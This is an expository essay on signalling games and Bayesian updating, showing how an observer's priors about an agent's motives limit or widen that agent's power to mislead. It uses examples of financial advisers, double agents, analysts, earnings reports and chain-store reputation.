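# How an observer's prior beliefs about an agent's goals limit or widen the agent's power to mislead

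## Types, priors and what counts as misleading

Game theorists speak of *signalling* when one party knows something that a second party needs to know, and the second has to infer it from what the first says or does. For example, a patient listens to a surgeon who earns more by operating, or an investor listens to an adviser who may have reasons to push one fund over another. The listener cannot see what the speaker wants and has only a prior belief about it. That belief largely determines how far the speaker can move the listener towards the truth or away from it, so an adviser whom everyone distrusts can do little harm or good.

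The *agent* sends signals, which may be words or visible conduct, and the *observer* sees them and acts. Much of the literature calls these two the "sender" and "receiver". The agent's *type* is whatever is fixed and private about it, here chiefly its goals. The observer's *prior* is the probability it gives to each possible type before any signal arrives.

A client is deciding whether to put his savings into a fund, and his adviser knows whether the fund is any good. She may be independent and want what the client wants, or she may be tied, meaning that the fund's seller pays her a commission on every sale. The client cannot tell which. Real clients have some reason to wonder: Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found misconduct records for 7% of US advisers, and for more than 15% at some of the largest firms. Misconduct is not the same as taking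 a commission, but roughly a third of the advisers with misconduct records were repeat offenders, which gives some support to the idea that conduct comes from a lasting type.

The idea of types goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on its guess about the second firm's costs, then on its guess about the second firm's guess about its own costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by imagining a lottery, held before play begins, that gives each player a type. Each player sees only part of the result, but everyone knows the odds. The prior is the odds of the lottery, so in the basic model it is correct by construction. Most later theory keeps this common lottery, but Harsanyi also extended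 the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit one, and he included a numerical example of how to exploit an opponent's erroneous beliefs.

### What one recommendation does

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief on new evidence. It is easiest to use in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

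Say the client thinks that four in five advisers are independent, so his prior odds are 4 to 1. He also thinks the fund is as likely to be good as bad. An independent adviser recommends the fund only if it is good, which is half the time, while a tied adviser always recommends it. So when the client hears a recommendation, the odds that this adviser is independent halve to 2 to 1, and the probability drops from 80% to 67%.

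The recommendation also changes the client's belief about the fund. Out of 100 such meetings, 50 concern a good fund, and the adviser recommends it every time. The other 50 concern a bad fund, which the adviser recommends in 10 cases because he is tied. So a recommended fund is good 50 times in 60, or 83% of the time, up from 50%. The client is right to leave less sure of the adviser and much surer of the fund.

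He had two priors, one about the world and one about the agent. The first was his belief about the fund before he heard the recommendation. The second affected the likelihood ratio. The recommendation counted five to one in the fund's favour because he thought only one adviser in five would recommend a bad fund. If he had thought half of all advisers were tied, the ratio would have been two to one and his belief that the fund was good would have risen only to 67%. If he had been certain that this adviser was tied, the ratio would have been one to one and the recommendation would not have changed his belief.

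A signal that is equally probable under every hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of one, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Tied and independent advisers both say that they put the client first, so the client learns nothing from hearing it. The philosophers Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, give an example with two equally likely states and a signal that the sender uses a quarter of the time in each, which leaves the receiver's probability for each state at one-half. Whatever its wording, a signal changes the receiver's beliefs only if some types send it more often than others.

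In an *equilibrium*, the agent and the observer each do the best they can given what the other does, and the observer's beliefs follow from the agent's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the observer is left with the prior. In a *separating* equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the observer learns the type. The adviser example falls between the two, because a warning against the fund reveals that the adviser is independent, while a recommendation could come from either type.

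*Cheap talk* is signalling with messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) points out that such games always have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. In some games every equilibrium is of this kind, for example when the agent wants the same action from the observer whatever the truth is. A client who knows that his adviser is tied is in that position. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk simply works and the view that nobody can believe it, and complain that economists sometimes assume one and sometimes the other. Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model shows how much information cheap talk can convey when interests partly agree. The adviser story is also cheap talk, and it is an equilibrium. The client buys on a recommendation because 83% is better than even odds, the tied adviser recommends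 because that makes the sale, and the independent adviser has no reason to misreport.

### Lean, spread and accuracy

People call a prior "trusting", "open-minded" or "naive" as if these words lay on one scale. They refer to three separate properties.

The first is the prior's *lean*, the weight it puts on types that deserve trust. The client at 80% leans further towards trust than one at 50%. An even split is the rather strong claim that half of all advisers are tied, though it can be mistaken for having no opinion.

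The *spread* of a prior, meaning how widely its weight is distributed across types of agent, matters most when the observer meets the same agent again. Suppose Anna thinks that all advisers are alike and that, when a fund is bad, each still recommends it one time in five, more or less at random. Ben thinks that four advisers in five never recommend a bad fund and the fifth always does. Both clients expect a bad fund to be recommended 20% of the time, so after a single recommendation both are 83% sure that the fund is good. If they then learn that it was bad, Anna still puts the chance of a repeat at one in five, but Ben concludes that this adviser always recommends bad funds and stops listening. Anna's prior is *confident* because its weight is on a narrow range of types, while Ben's is *diffuse* because its weight is on very different ones. To study repeated meetings, theorists add *committed*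 types, which always behave in one fixed way.

A prior is *accurate* if its probabilities match the real frequencies, which depend on the population the agent comes from. A client who assumes that 7% of advisers have misconduct records is right for the country as a whole. But if his adviser works at one of the firms where Egan and colleagues found a rate above 15%, the real figure is more than double his estimate. A prior's lean and spread don't determine whether it is accurate. A trusting prior can be correct, a suspicious one can be badly wrong, and a confident one can be either.

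### Lying without deceiving, and the reverse

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words, whether or not it convinces anyone. A message is deceptive if it leaves the observer's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have.

Sobel makes "further from the truth" exact. Message *m* is deceptive in a given state if there is another message *n*, one that leaves the true state some probability, such that

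belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (a belief that gives the truth no chance)

for some *p* below one. With only two possible states this comes down to something simple: the observer gives the truth a lower probability after *m* than after *n*. When a tied adviser recommends a bad fund, the client gives the truth ("this fund is bad") a probability of 17%. Had she warned him off, he would have given it 100%. The recommendation is deceptive, with *p* equal to one-sixth.

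Many lies deceive nobody. Letters of recommendation overstate the candidate's gifts, but readers know this and discount the praise, so they end up with about the right opinion. In a starker example from *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023), Alice tells Bob that it is midnight while they are standing outdoors at midday.

An agent can deceive just as easily with the truth. Suppose the tied adviser, for once, truthfully warns the client off a bad fund. The client believes that tied advisers never do this, so he becomes certain that she is independent. He is now right about the fund, but his belief about the adviser is further from the truth than if she had recommended the fund. Since a message can inform an observer on one question and deceive him on another, there is good reason to keep the prior about the agent separate from the prior about the world.

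It follows from the definition that nobody can deceive an observer whose beliefs do not respond to messages, and that there is no deception in a separating equilibrium, where the observer always learns the truth. Ignoring all messages therefore prevents deception, but it also means losing useful information. A client who ignores all advisers does no better than a coin toss, while one who follows the recommendation makes the right choice nine times in ten and is sold a bad fund by a tied adviser in the tenth case. Sobel argues more generally that in cheap talk the observer prefers, in advance, an equilibrium in which he will sometimes get a damaging message to one in which he hears nothing useful.

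Sobel measures deception against the agent's other options, whereas Fallis and Lewis compare the observer's beliefs before and after the signal, and also require that the sender benefit from misleading. Suppose an adviser knows that the first of three funds is the good one, but says only that the good one is not the third. The client moves from one-third on each fund to one-half on each of the first two. Because this is an improvement, it is not deception by Fallis and Lewis's standard, though it is by Sobel's if the adviser could have named the fund. Fallis and Lewis's standard also implies, awkwardly, that some firefly mimicry is not deceptive. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once the imitation has settled into an equilibrium, a male can infer from the signal that a female of one genus or the other is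 nearby, but the signal does not change the relative odds of the two. Fallis and Lewis therefore conclude that it does not deceive him, though they agree that it seems to.

Eilat and Neeman choose a third benchmark, the belief that the observer *should* have formed if the agent had kept to her equilibrium strategy. On this view, no deception occurs in equilibrium. The tied adviser does not deceive the client by recommending bad funds, because the client expects tied advisers to do so. This benchmark suits their study of what an agent can credibly say when departing from the expected message lowers the agent's payoff. It is much less useful for measuring an agent's power to mislead, because it excludes the central case by definition. Sobel's benchmark is better for that purpose because it holds the observer's way of interpreting messages fixed and measures the effect of the agent's choice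 among them. In the same spirit, an agent's *room to mislead* is how far an agent of a given type can move the observer's belief or action away from what the truth warrants.

### Right on average and wrong today

The client in the story has made no mistake. His priors are correct, he knows exactly how each type of adviser behaves, and he applies Bayes' rule. In 60 meetings out of 100 he ends up 83% confident that the fund is good, and in the other 40 his confidence falls to zero. This averages out to the 50% he began with, so on average he hasn't been fooled. But in 10 of the 60 meetings that leave him 83% confident, he buys a bad fund.

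Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that whatever the true state, an observer's expected belief in it after a signal is never lower than before. In their example, Alice thinks a die has a 10% chance of being loaded. A fair die shows a five one time in six, and the loaded one shows it one time in five. If the die is loaded, a single throw has a four in five chance of showing something other than a five, which would lower her belief that it is loaded from 10% to 9.6%. A five would raise her belief enough that the average over both outcomes is 10.06%. Francetich and Kreps also limit the chance that the evidence leads an observer far astray. For an observer who starts at 50% on the truth, the chance of being below one in a thousand at any given later date is at most about one in ten.

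If the fund is bad, the client's expected belief that it is bad rises from 50% to 83%, because four advisers in five are independent and will warn him. But that average covers all the advisers he might have met. If his adviser is tied, his belief that the fund is bad always falls to 17%. The theorem still holds for him if the "state" includes the adviser's type, since the probability he gives to the exact truth, a bad fund *and* a tied adviser, rises from 10% to 17%. Even so, he is more mistaken about the quality of the fund he is about to put his savings into.

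The theorem of Francetich and Kreps also requires the observer to know how probable each signal is in each state. The client therefore needs a correct prior about the adviser, though not about the fund, because he uses it to work out how often a bad fund receives a recommendation. Suppose nine in ten advisers at the firm are tied, but he assumes one in five. If the fund is bad, he has a 90% chance of hearing a recommendation, which lowers his belief that it is bad to 17%, and a 10% chance of hearing a warning, which raises it to 100%. The average is 25%, half of what he started with, so he would have been better off not asking.

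## One signal from an agent whose motives are unknown

The tied adviser wanted a sale and did not care whether the client lost by it. The damage is easier to measure when the agent wants the observer to be wrong. Suppose a general knows that the enemy will come through either the north pass or the south pass, with equal probability, and an informant knows which. With probability α the informant is loyal and always tells the truth. Otherwise she is a double agent who wants the general's troops in the wrong place. The general divides his army between the passes, and his loss is the square of the share he sends to the wrong one.

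Joel Sobel studied this kind of adviser in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), long before he defined deception. In his model, an observer repeatedly meets someone whose motives are uncertain and has to decide whether to trust the adviser. Experimenters have since had people play a similar game for twenty periods. The version below has a single meeting, and its calculation and numbers are original to this report.

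### How far to trust a possible enemy

*Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little 2023) shows that when losses are squared, the observer's best action equals his probability. A general who is 70% sure of the north pass should send 70% of his army there. With no information, he sends half his army to each pass and loses 1/4 whatever happens. The double agent's power to mislead him is therefore the amount by which she can raise his loss above 1/4.

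Suppose first that α is above one-half and that the double agent always lies. The informant is then right with probability α, so the general sends a share α of his army where she points. A lie puts that share in the wrong place, and the general's loss is α². If the double agent told the truth, only a share 1 − α would be in the wrong place. Lying does more damage, so the double agent has no reason to stop.

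When α, the probability that the informant is loyal, is below one-half, a double agent can't always lie. If she did, reports would be wrong more often than right, the general would do the opposite of what he heard, and she would do better by telling the truth. Instead, she lies with probability 1/(2(1 − α)), which makes the report right exactly half the time. If one informant in five is loyal, for example, double agents lie 62.5% of the time. The general learns nothing from the report, so a double agent can't mislead him and a loyal informant can't help him. He loses 1/4, the same as he would with no informant.

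Above one-half the general listens, and the numbers look like this:

| Probability that the informant is loyal (α) | Loss when a double agent lies (α²) | Expected extra harm from double agents | Average loss over all informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.044 | 0.24 |
| 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.079 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.056 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

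The expected extra harm is the chance of meeting a double agent times the damage she does beyond 1/4:

expected extra harm = (1 − α)(α² − 1/4)

It peaks at α = (2 + √7)/6, or about 0.77. More trust makes each lie more damaging, but if the prior is correct, more trust also means that double agents are rarer, and past 0.77 the second effect is larger. The general's average loss, α(1 − α), keeps falling as α rises above one-half, so he is right to listen throughout that range. Someone whose job is specifically to prevent sabotage should still worry most about populations in which roughly three informants in four are loyal.

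So far, the general has known the true share of loyal informants, α. Suppose he instead believes it is *t*, with *t* above one-half. He sends a share *t* where the informant points, and the expected extra harm becomes (1 − α)(*t*² − 1/4). The harm no longer peaks, because his trust can rise without double agents becoming rarer. If 60% are loyal and he believes 90% are, the expected extra harm is 0.224 instead of 0.044, about five times as much.

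His average loss under a mistaken prior has a simple form:

average loss = α(1 − α) + (*t* − α)²

If 60% of informants are loyal but he believes 90% are, he loses 0.33, more than the 0.25 he would lose by ignoring the informant. In general, overtrust makes listening worse than ignoring when his belief *t* exceeds the loyal share α by more than α exceeds one-half. If more than three-quarters of informants are loyal, even blind trust is better than ignoring them.

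The formula also gives the same penalty for trusting too little as for trusting too much, as long as the general still listens. If 90% of informants are loyal and he believes 60% are, his average loss doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. Four-fifths of that loss comes from loyal informants whose reports he only partly used, and a count of successful deceptions would leave it out.

### How sure to be about the bias

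The general did not know whether he faced a friend or an enemy. Often an observer is fairly sure of the direction of an agent's bias and unsure only of its size. In that case, the spread of the observer's prior matters more than its mean. A second original calculation separates the effects of spread and mean.

An adviser tells a client by how many percentage points a fund will beat the market. The true figure follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each adviser adds her own fixed amount of exaggeration, and these amounts also follow a bell curve, with mean *b̄* and variance *s*². The client, who knows all this, subtracts the average exaggeration and then shrinks what is left:

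estimate = (report − *b̄*) / (1 + *s*²)

Now he meets an adviser who exaggerates by two points more than average. Her room to mislead is how many points this extra exaggeration moves his estimate.

| Spread of the client's prior (*s*) | Weight on the corrected report | Shift caused by two extra points | Error variance that remains, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
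| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A client with a diffuse prior is much harder to mislead, but he also learns much less. At *s* = 2 he keeps 80% of his original uncertainty. If the fund is two points better than the market and an average adviser tells him so, his estimate rises by only 0.4 points.

The average exaggeration *b̄* does not appear in the table. Expecting advisers to exaggerate does not protect a client who is certain how much they exaggerate. A client who is certain that advisers add five points is as easy to mislead as one who is certain that they add nothing. An adviser has to add seven points to shift the first client by two, and two points to shift the second by the same amount.

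In the top row, the client is certain that every adviser adds exactly *b̄*. If he is right, he recovers the truth and nobody can mislead him. But if an adviser adds at least two more than *b̄*, the client attributes the whole excess to the fund, because his prior rules out such an adviser. At *s* = 1, his prior implies that about one adviser in 44 adds that much, and at *s* = 2, about one in six.

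When a client's prior is correct, his remaining error comes partly from the variation in exaggeration that reaches his estimate and partly from his own discounting of true news. At *s* = 1 each contributes 0.25. At *s* = 2 exaggeration contributes 0.16 and discounting 0.64. So as advisers become more varied, the average damage from exaggeration rises at first and then falls, much as the damage from double agents does as α increases.

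The constant weight comes from the bell curves and does not hold in general. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, describe a model by Blanes in which the sender may be truthful, and the receiver thinks truthfulness less likely the higher the message is. That seems closer to how people treat a report that is too good to be true.

### When talk is free, even a known bias costs information

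Each adviser so far has added a fixed amount, regardless of how the client responded. A real adviser who sees the client subtract one point can add two. Crawford and Sobel (1982) solved this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* for an adviser whose bias the client knows exactly. In equilibrium, the adviser can only report which of several intervals the truth lies in.

For example, suppose a fund's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the adviser wants the client's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which lead the client to estimate 0.15 and 0.65. If the quality is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like the client to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so she is indifferent between the messages. Below 0.3 she prefers the low message, and above it the high one. Both messages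 are true, but the client could not trust a finer set of messages, because the adviser would exaggerate. If she wants the estimate to be at least 0.25 too high, the client cannot trust even two messages and learns nothing.

In this equilibrium, the client's estimates are correct on average, so the adviser doesn't get the inflated estimate she wanted. Her known bias does make his estimates less precise. Their error variance is 0.031, compared with zero if she had been candid and 0.083 with no advice. Kartik and colleagues describe the incentive to deceive in this model as self-defeating. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that the observer does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar, provided they coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals.

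A recommendation can still carry some weight when the adviser's bias is known. Chung and Harbaugh studied an expert advising a customer who could buy one of two products or nothing, where the expert benefited from either sale. The theory predicted that customers who knew the expert favoured one product would partly discount recommendations for it and would more often buy nothing. Behaviour in their experiment largely matched these predictions.

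### Analysts who may or may not be biased

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, add doubt about the motive. Their stock analyst either wants investors to have the right estimate or wants it to be too high by a fixed amount, and investors cannot tell which. Any such doubt prevents the analyst from revealing everything she knows. Under certain conditions, an unbiased analyst can still convey precise bad news, because a biased one would not want to report it. Precise good news is never credible, because a biased analyst with a worse stock would say the same thing. Investors instead get a few broad categories, much like the "buy" and "hold" ratings that brokerages use.

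In this example, quality again runs from 0 to 1, and half of all analysts have the same bias of 0.1 as before. In the equilibrium with two messages, by an original calculation, unbiased analysts say "buy" when quality is above about 0.45, and biased ones when it is above about 0.35. Biased analysts say "buy" 65% of the time and unbiased ones 55%. Investors who hear "buy" estimate the quality at 0.70. The true average is 0.68 for stocks recommended by biased analysts and 0.73 for those recommended by unbiased ones.

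So investors are right on average about recommended stocks, but slightly too optimistic about those the biased analyst recommends and slightly too pessimistic about those the unbiased analyst recommends. The error on a single stock can be larger. If a stock is worth 0.40, the unbiased analyst advises against buying it, and investors estimate its value at 0.20, which is 0.20 too low. The biased analyst recommends it, and they estimate 0.70, which is 0.30 too high. When everybody knew the analyst was biased, she could not raise their estimates this way, because they could not mistake her for an unbiased analyst.

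### When distortion has a price

Inflating an earnings report takes effort and brings legal risk, so company managers distort their reports only as far as the gain justifies. In *Reporting Bias*, Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) model a stock market that doesn't know how much a manager gains from a higher share price. The gain per unit of price, *x*, may be positive or negative, since some managers would like a lower price. The cost of distorting the report by *b* is *cb*²/2. The market corrects the report for the average distortion, then sets the price in proportion to the corrected report, with weight β.

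Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, a set of slides on the paper, derives the equilibrium in two steps. The manager's best distortion is

*b* = β*x*/*c*

so she distorts more when the market gives her report more weight. The market, in turn, chooses its weight in view of how much distortion it expects and how variable that distortion is:

β = σ*ᵥ*² / (σ*ᵥ*² + σ*ₙ*² + (β/*c*)²σ*ₓ*²)

Here σ*ᵥ*² is the variance of the firm's true value, σ*ₙ*² is the variance of the noise in what the manager sees, and σ*ₓ*² is the market's uncertainty about her motive. β appears on both sides of the equation, but exactly one value satisfies it. The weight shrinks as the market's uncertainty about her motive grows.

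To compare this with the adviser who adds a fixed amount, set σ*ᵥ*² and *c* to 1 and σ*ₙ*² to 0. The equation then becomes β + β³σ*ₓ*² = 1. The results, again an original calculation, are as follows for a manager whose motive is two units stronger than the market expects:

| Spread of the market's prior about motives (σ*ₓ*) | Weight on the report (β) | Shift in price from the stronger motive | Error variance that remains |
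|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The protection is about as good as before, but the observer loses less information. With fixed exaggeration, a spread of 2 left the client with 80% of his uncertainty, and here it leaves the market with 50%. The market learns more because the manager has less to gain from distorting her report when the market gives it less weight. She therefore distorts it less, and the report deserves more weight than it otherwise would. An observer who could commit in advance to underweighting reports might reduce distortion further.

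If managers tend to want a high price, the average distortion also falls as the market becomes less sure of their motives. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) separates investors' uncertainty about the firm from their uncertainty about the manager's incentives. When investors know more about the firm itself, they rely less on the manager's report, and she distorts it less. But the price reacts more strongly to her report when they know more about her incentives, so she distorts it more.

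An agent's room to mislead depends on how far the bias in its reports departs from what the observer expects and on how strongly the observer reacts, so the amount of bias alone is a poor measure of it. In the top row of the table, the manager distorts most, but if her motive is the one the market expects, the market subtracts her distortion in full and the price is exactly right.

The manager may even wish that she could not distort at all. Before she learns her own motive, the option to distort is worth, on average,

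β²(σ*ₓ*² − μ*ₓ*²) / 2*c*

to her, where μ*ₓ* is the motive that the market expects. If the market knows her motive exactly and it isn't zero, this is negative. She pays to inflate the report and the market takes the inflation out again, but she can't stop, because the market would mark down an honest report as well. The option is worth having only if the market is sufficiently unsure what she wants. Fischer and Verrecchia present this as a condition under which managers would lobby to keep their flexibility in reporting.

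Once a manager knows her motive, she gains from the freedom to distort if that motive is further from the market's expectation than the expectation is from zero. The more the market has misjudged her motive, the more valuable this freedom is to her. If the market expects a motive of 1, a manager with a motive of 3 gains, and so does one with a motive of −1, who wants a lower price. A manager with a motive of 1 loses.

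### Observers who take messages at face value

Everyone in these models understands how each type of agent behaves, but many real people do not. A credulous observer believes whatever the agent says, which amounts to a prior with all its weight on the truthful type. Kartik and colleagues credit Vincent Crawford's 2003 work with the first analysis of how such limits on reasoning affect communication. Crawford studied lies about intentions in a game where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match, as when a defender has to guess which of two places an attacker will strike.

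Kartik and colleagues turn to lies about facts. A stock analyst knows a share's true value *x* and wants the market's average estimate to be *x* + *b*. A fraction *q* of investors believe her literally and the rest are fully strategic. In equilibrium she reports

*x* + *b*/*q*

The strategic investors know the formula, so they subtract *b*/*q* and get the true share, *x*. The credulous ones overestimate the share by *b*/*q*. The average estimate across all investors is therefore *x* + *b*, which is what the analyst wanted.

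If half of investors are credulous and *b* is 1, each credulous investor overestimates the share by 2. If one in ten is credulous, each overestimates it by 10. The analyst gets her preferred average however few credulous investors there are, because she misleads each of them more when there are fewer. In this model, widespread scepticism therefore makes the remaining believers worse off.

She does less well against a single observer who *might* be credulous. With quadratic losses her report is the same, *x* + *b*/*q*, where *q* is now the probability that the observer believes it. But she now cares about one person's estimate instead of an average over many, and either possible estimate is wrong from her point of view. A strategic observer estimates *x*, which is too low for her, and a credulous one goes far beyond even the inflated estimate she wanted. Her expected loss is *b*²(1/*q* − 1),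 or 9*b*² when *q* is one in ten. If she could only tell the truth, and the observer knew it, she would lose just *b*². For this to happen, the agent only has to think that the observer may be credulous, even if she is mistaken.

These results assume that the agent's claims have no upper limit, but ratings and exam grades have a maximum. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a scale with a maximum, where lying carries a penalty and the observer is fully strategic. Agents with low values still reveal them through inflated reports, while those with high values bunch together at the top, so the observer cannot tell them apart. Reports come close to the truth if the penalty is very large, but if it is close to zero, they become extremely inflated and the bunch at the top is large.

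Credulous observers also change the case for regulation. If all investors were strategic, a bank's conflict of interest would reduce the information it could credibly give but would not bias anyone's decisions, and the bank would have good reason to separate its research from its investment business. If some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from deceiving them and may prefer to keep the two businesses together. Kartik and colleagues suggest that this could justify making the separation compulsory, which would protect credulous investors without affecting those who can already decode the bank's reports.

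## Building a false reputation and spending it

The double agent in the earlier example met the general only once, so she had no reason to avoid lying. If she expects to advise him again, a lie now means he won't believe her later, because he soon sees which pass the enemy used. Sobel modeled this tradeoff in 1985. In his model, an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy reports repeatedly, on matters of varying importance, and the observer learns after each decision whether the report was true. A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy, and the observer stops believing her reports. An enemy wants the observer to be wrong, but she reports accurately until the stakes are high enough that she would gain more from a lie than from keeping the observer's trust.

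In the Second World War, German intelligence took over part of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept its radios transmitting to Moscow. At first, some of the information the Germans sent was accurate and important. In the theory of Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), an agent in such a relationship typically builds trust first and then exploits it, which destroys the trust.

### How the prior sets the pace

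Suppose the general meets his informant twice, and the second meeting matters five times as much as the first. As before, he divides his army according to how far he trusts the report, and a double agent tries to maximize the general's total loss. The table shows the equilibrium, calculated for this report. Harm is the general's loss with a double agent minus his loss with no informant.

| Prior probability that the informant is loyal | Chance that a double agent lies at the first meeting | Reputation after a true first report | Harm a double agent expects to do |
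|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 19% | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 2.55 |

The third column comes from Bayes' rule:

reputation after a true report = prior probability of loyalty / probability that the report is true

At a prior of 0.8, every double agent tells the truth at the first meeting. The general knows this, so he learns nothing about the agent from a true report, and her reputation doesn't change. At the second meeting, a double agent uses the trust he started with to send 80% of his army to the wrong pass.

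At a prior of 0.3, the general would ignore the agent's second report unless her reputation first rose above one-half. It can rise only if some double agents lie early and expose themselves, as 62% do. The rest reach the important meeting with a reputation of 0.53, which is barely enough for a lie to do any damage. For a double agent who starts at 0.3, expected harm never exceeds 0.11, however large the second stake is. For one who starts at 0.8, it grows by 0.39 with every unit added to that stake.

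The general still does better on average by listening. At 0.8, his average loss over the two meetings is 0.8, compared with 1.5 without an informant. Part of this reduction comes from double agents who tell him the truth at the first meeting.

The prior also affects how well a trial period works. A double agent is certain to tell the truth at the first meeting only if the second matters at least 1/(α² − 1/4) times as much, where α is again the probability that the informant is loyal. That ratio is 2.6 when α is 0.8 and 9.1 when α is 0.6. If the two meetings matter equally and α is 0.8, 83% of double agents lie at the first one. A trusting observer therefore learns nothing from a trial on trivial matters, while a trial on matters nearly as important as the real ones exposes most double agents but lets them do some damage.

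Sometimes one of the parties can choose the stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies repeated cheap talk in which only the observer knows how far their interests conflict. It finds that if the conflict may be large, the stakes start small and grow.

A long relationship by itself does little for a double agent. If every meeting matters equally, she can't expect to do more total harm over a thousand meetings than she would with one fully believed lie. Every true report she gives helps the general exactly as much as it hurts her, so she has no reason to keep giving them unless a later meeting will matter more. The agent in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, whom two rival intelligence agencies force to work for both, also has poor prospects. The arrangement lasts only while each agency's beliefs stay within a certain range, and it always eventually collapses.

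### The chain store that nobody challenges

The situation is very different for an agent who profits in every round in which the imitation works. The standard example is a chain store with a monopoly in many towns. In each town in turn, a competitor decides whether to enter. If it enters, the store either shares the market or fights with ruinous price cuts. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), a competitor that enters gains *b* if the store shares and loses 1 − *b* if it fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. Staying out brings the competitor nothing, so it enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below *b*. The store loses 1 if it fights, gets 0 if it shares, and gains more than 1 if the competitor stays out.

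The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that the intuitive strategy of fighting the first few entrants to frighten off the rest can't work if everyone knows the incumbent's payoffs. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the incumbent shares, and the last entrant comes in whatever happened before. A fight in the second-last town would therefore achieve nothing, so the incumbent shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even an entrant who had watched the incumbent fight every predecessor would still expect it to share.

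Kreps and Wilson add a small probability that the incumbent is "strong", meaning that it likes fighting and always does it. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the payoffs above. If *p* is the entrants' current probability that it is strong, the last entrant stays out when *p* is above *b*, because only a strong incumbent would fight the last entrant.

With two rounds left, a weak incumbent has a reason to fight, since a fight may scare off the last entrant. If it always fought, though, a fight would prove nothing. If it hardly ever fought, a fight would be so convincing that fighting would always pay. When *p* is below *b*, it therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to exactly *b*. By the same formula as for the informant, the overall chance of a fight must then be *p*/*b*. The entrant stays out if this is above *b*, which means if *p* is above *b*². Repeating the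 step for earlier rounds gives the general rule. With *n* rounds left, entrants stay out if

*p* > *b*ⁿ

Since *b* is below one, *b*ⁿ shrinks quickly as *n* grows, so a tiny *p* is enough to deter entry when many rounds remain. If *b* is 0.5 and the prior *p* is 1%, the threshold with seven rounds left is 0.8%, and the entrant stays out. With six left, the threshold is 1.6%, and the entrant comes in. In a chain of 100 towns, a weak incumbent therefore keeps entrants out of the first 94 without fighting anyone.

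| Prior that the incumbent is strong | Rounds left when protection ends, *b* = 0.5 | Rounds left when protection ends, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 22 |
| 1% | 7 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 66 |
| One in a million | 20 | 132 |

With *b* = 0.5, making the entrants ten times as sure that the incumbent is weak opens only about three more towns to entry. Making entry attractive enough that entrants accept a 90% risk of a fight opens many more.

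Once protection ends, a weak incumbent has to gamble. In the 1% example, with six rounds left, it fights the entrant 31% of the time. Fighting raises its reputation from 1% to 3.1%, and each further entry that it fights doubles its reputation. If it gives way once, everyone knows that it is weak and all later entrants come in.

For the first 94 towns, though, the incumbent's reputation for being strong stays at 1%. The entrants are 99% sure that it is weak, and they are right. They stay out because even a weak incumbent would fight when it has so much to protect, so it doesn't need to mislead them about its type. Its power to mislead shows in their actions. For 94 rounds they act as if they knew it was strong, although an entrant who could prove to everyone that it was weak would come in.

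Milgrom and Roberts reach much the same result by assuming a different kind of doubt. Their incumbent always loses money by fighting, but entrants think it might be following a simple rule, such as "always fight" or "always share". As these doubts shrink towards zero, fights become extremely rare, but the probability that the threat deters entry does not fall to zero. Anyone who judged the threat by counting fights would therefore badly underestimate it.

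This protection depends on the incumbent's patience, because fighting lowers its profit today and raises it only later. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more when the horizon is longer and the incumbent discounts the future less. In Kreps and Wilson's model, if staying unchallenged is worth 2 per round, a weak incumbent that values the next round's profit at less than a third of this round's gives way to the first entrant, and *p* has to exceed *b* itself to keep anyone out.

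Entrants can also have a reputation. In another version, the incumbent faces the same entrant every time and can't rule out that this entrant gains from entering even if the incumbent fights. Neither side is then safe from a challenge. Kreps and Wilson compare the result to a game of chicken, in which each weak player usually holds out for one more round, at a loss, until one gives in. An agent therefore loses much of its protection when the observer might be the sort that always tests it, but the tests can harm both of them.

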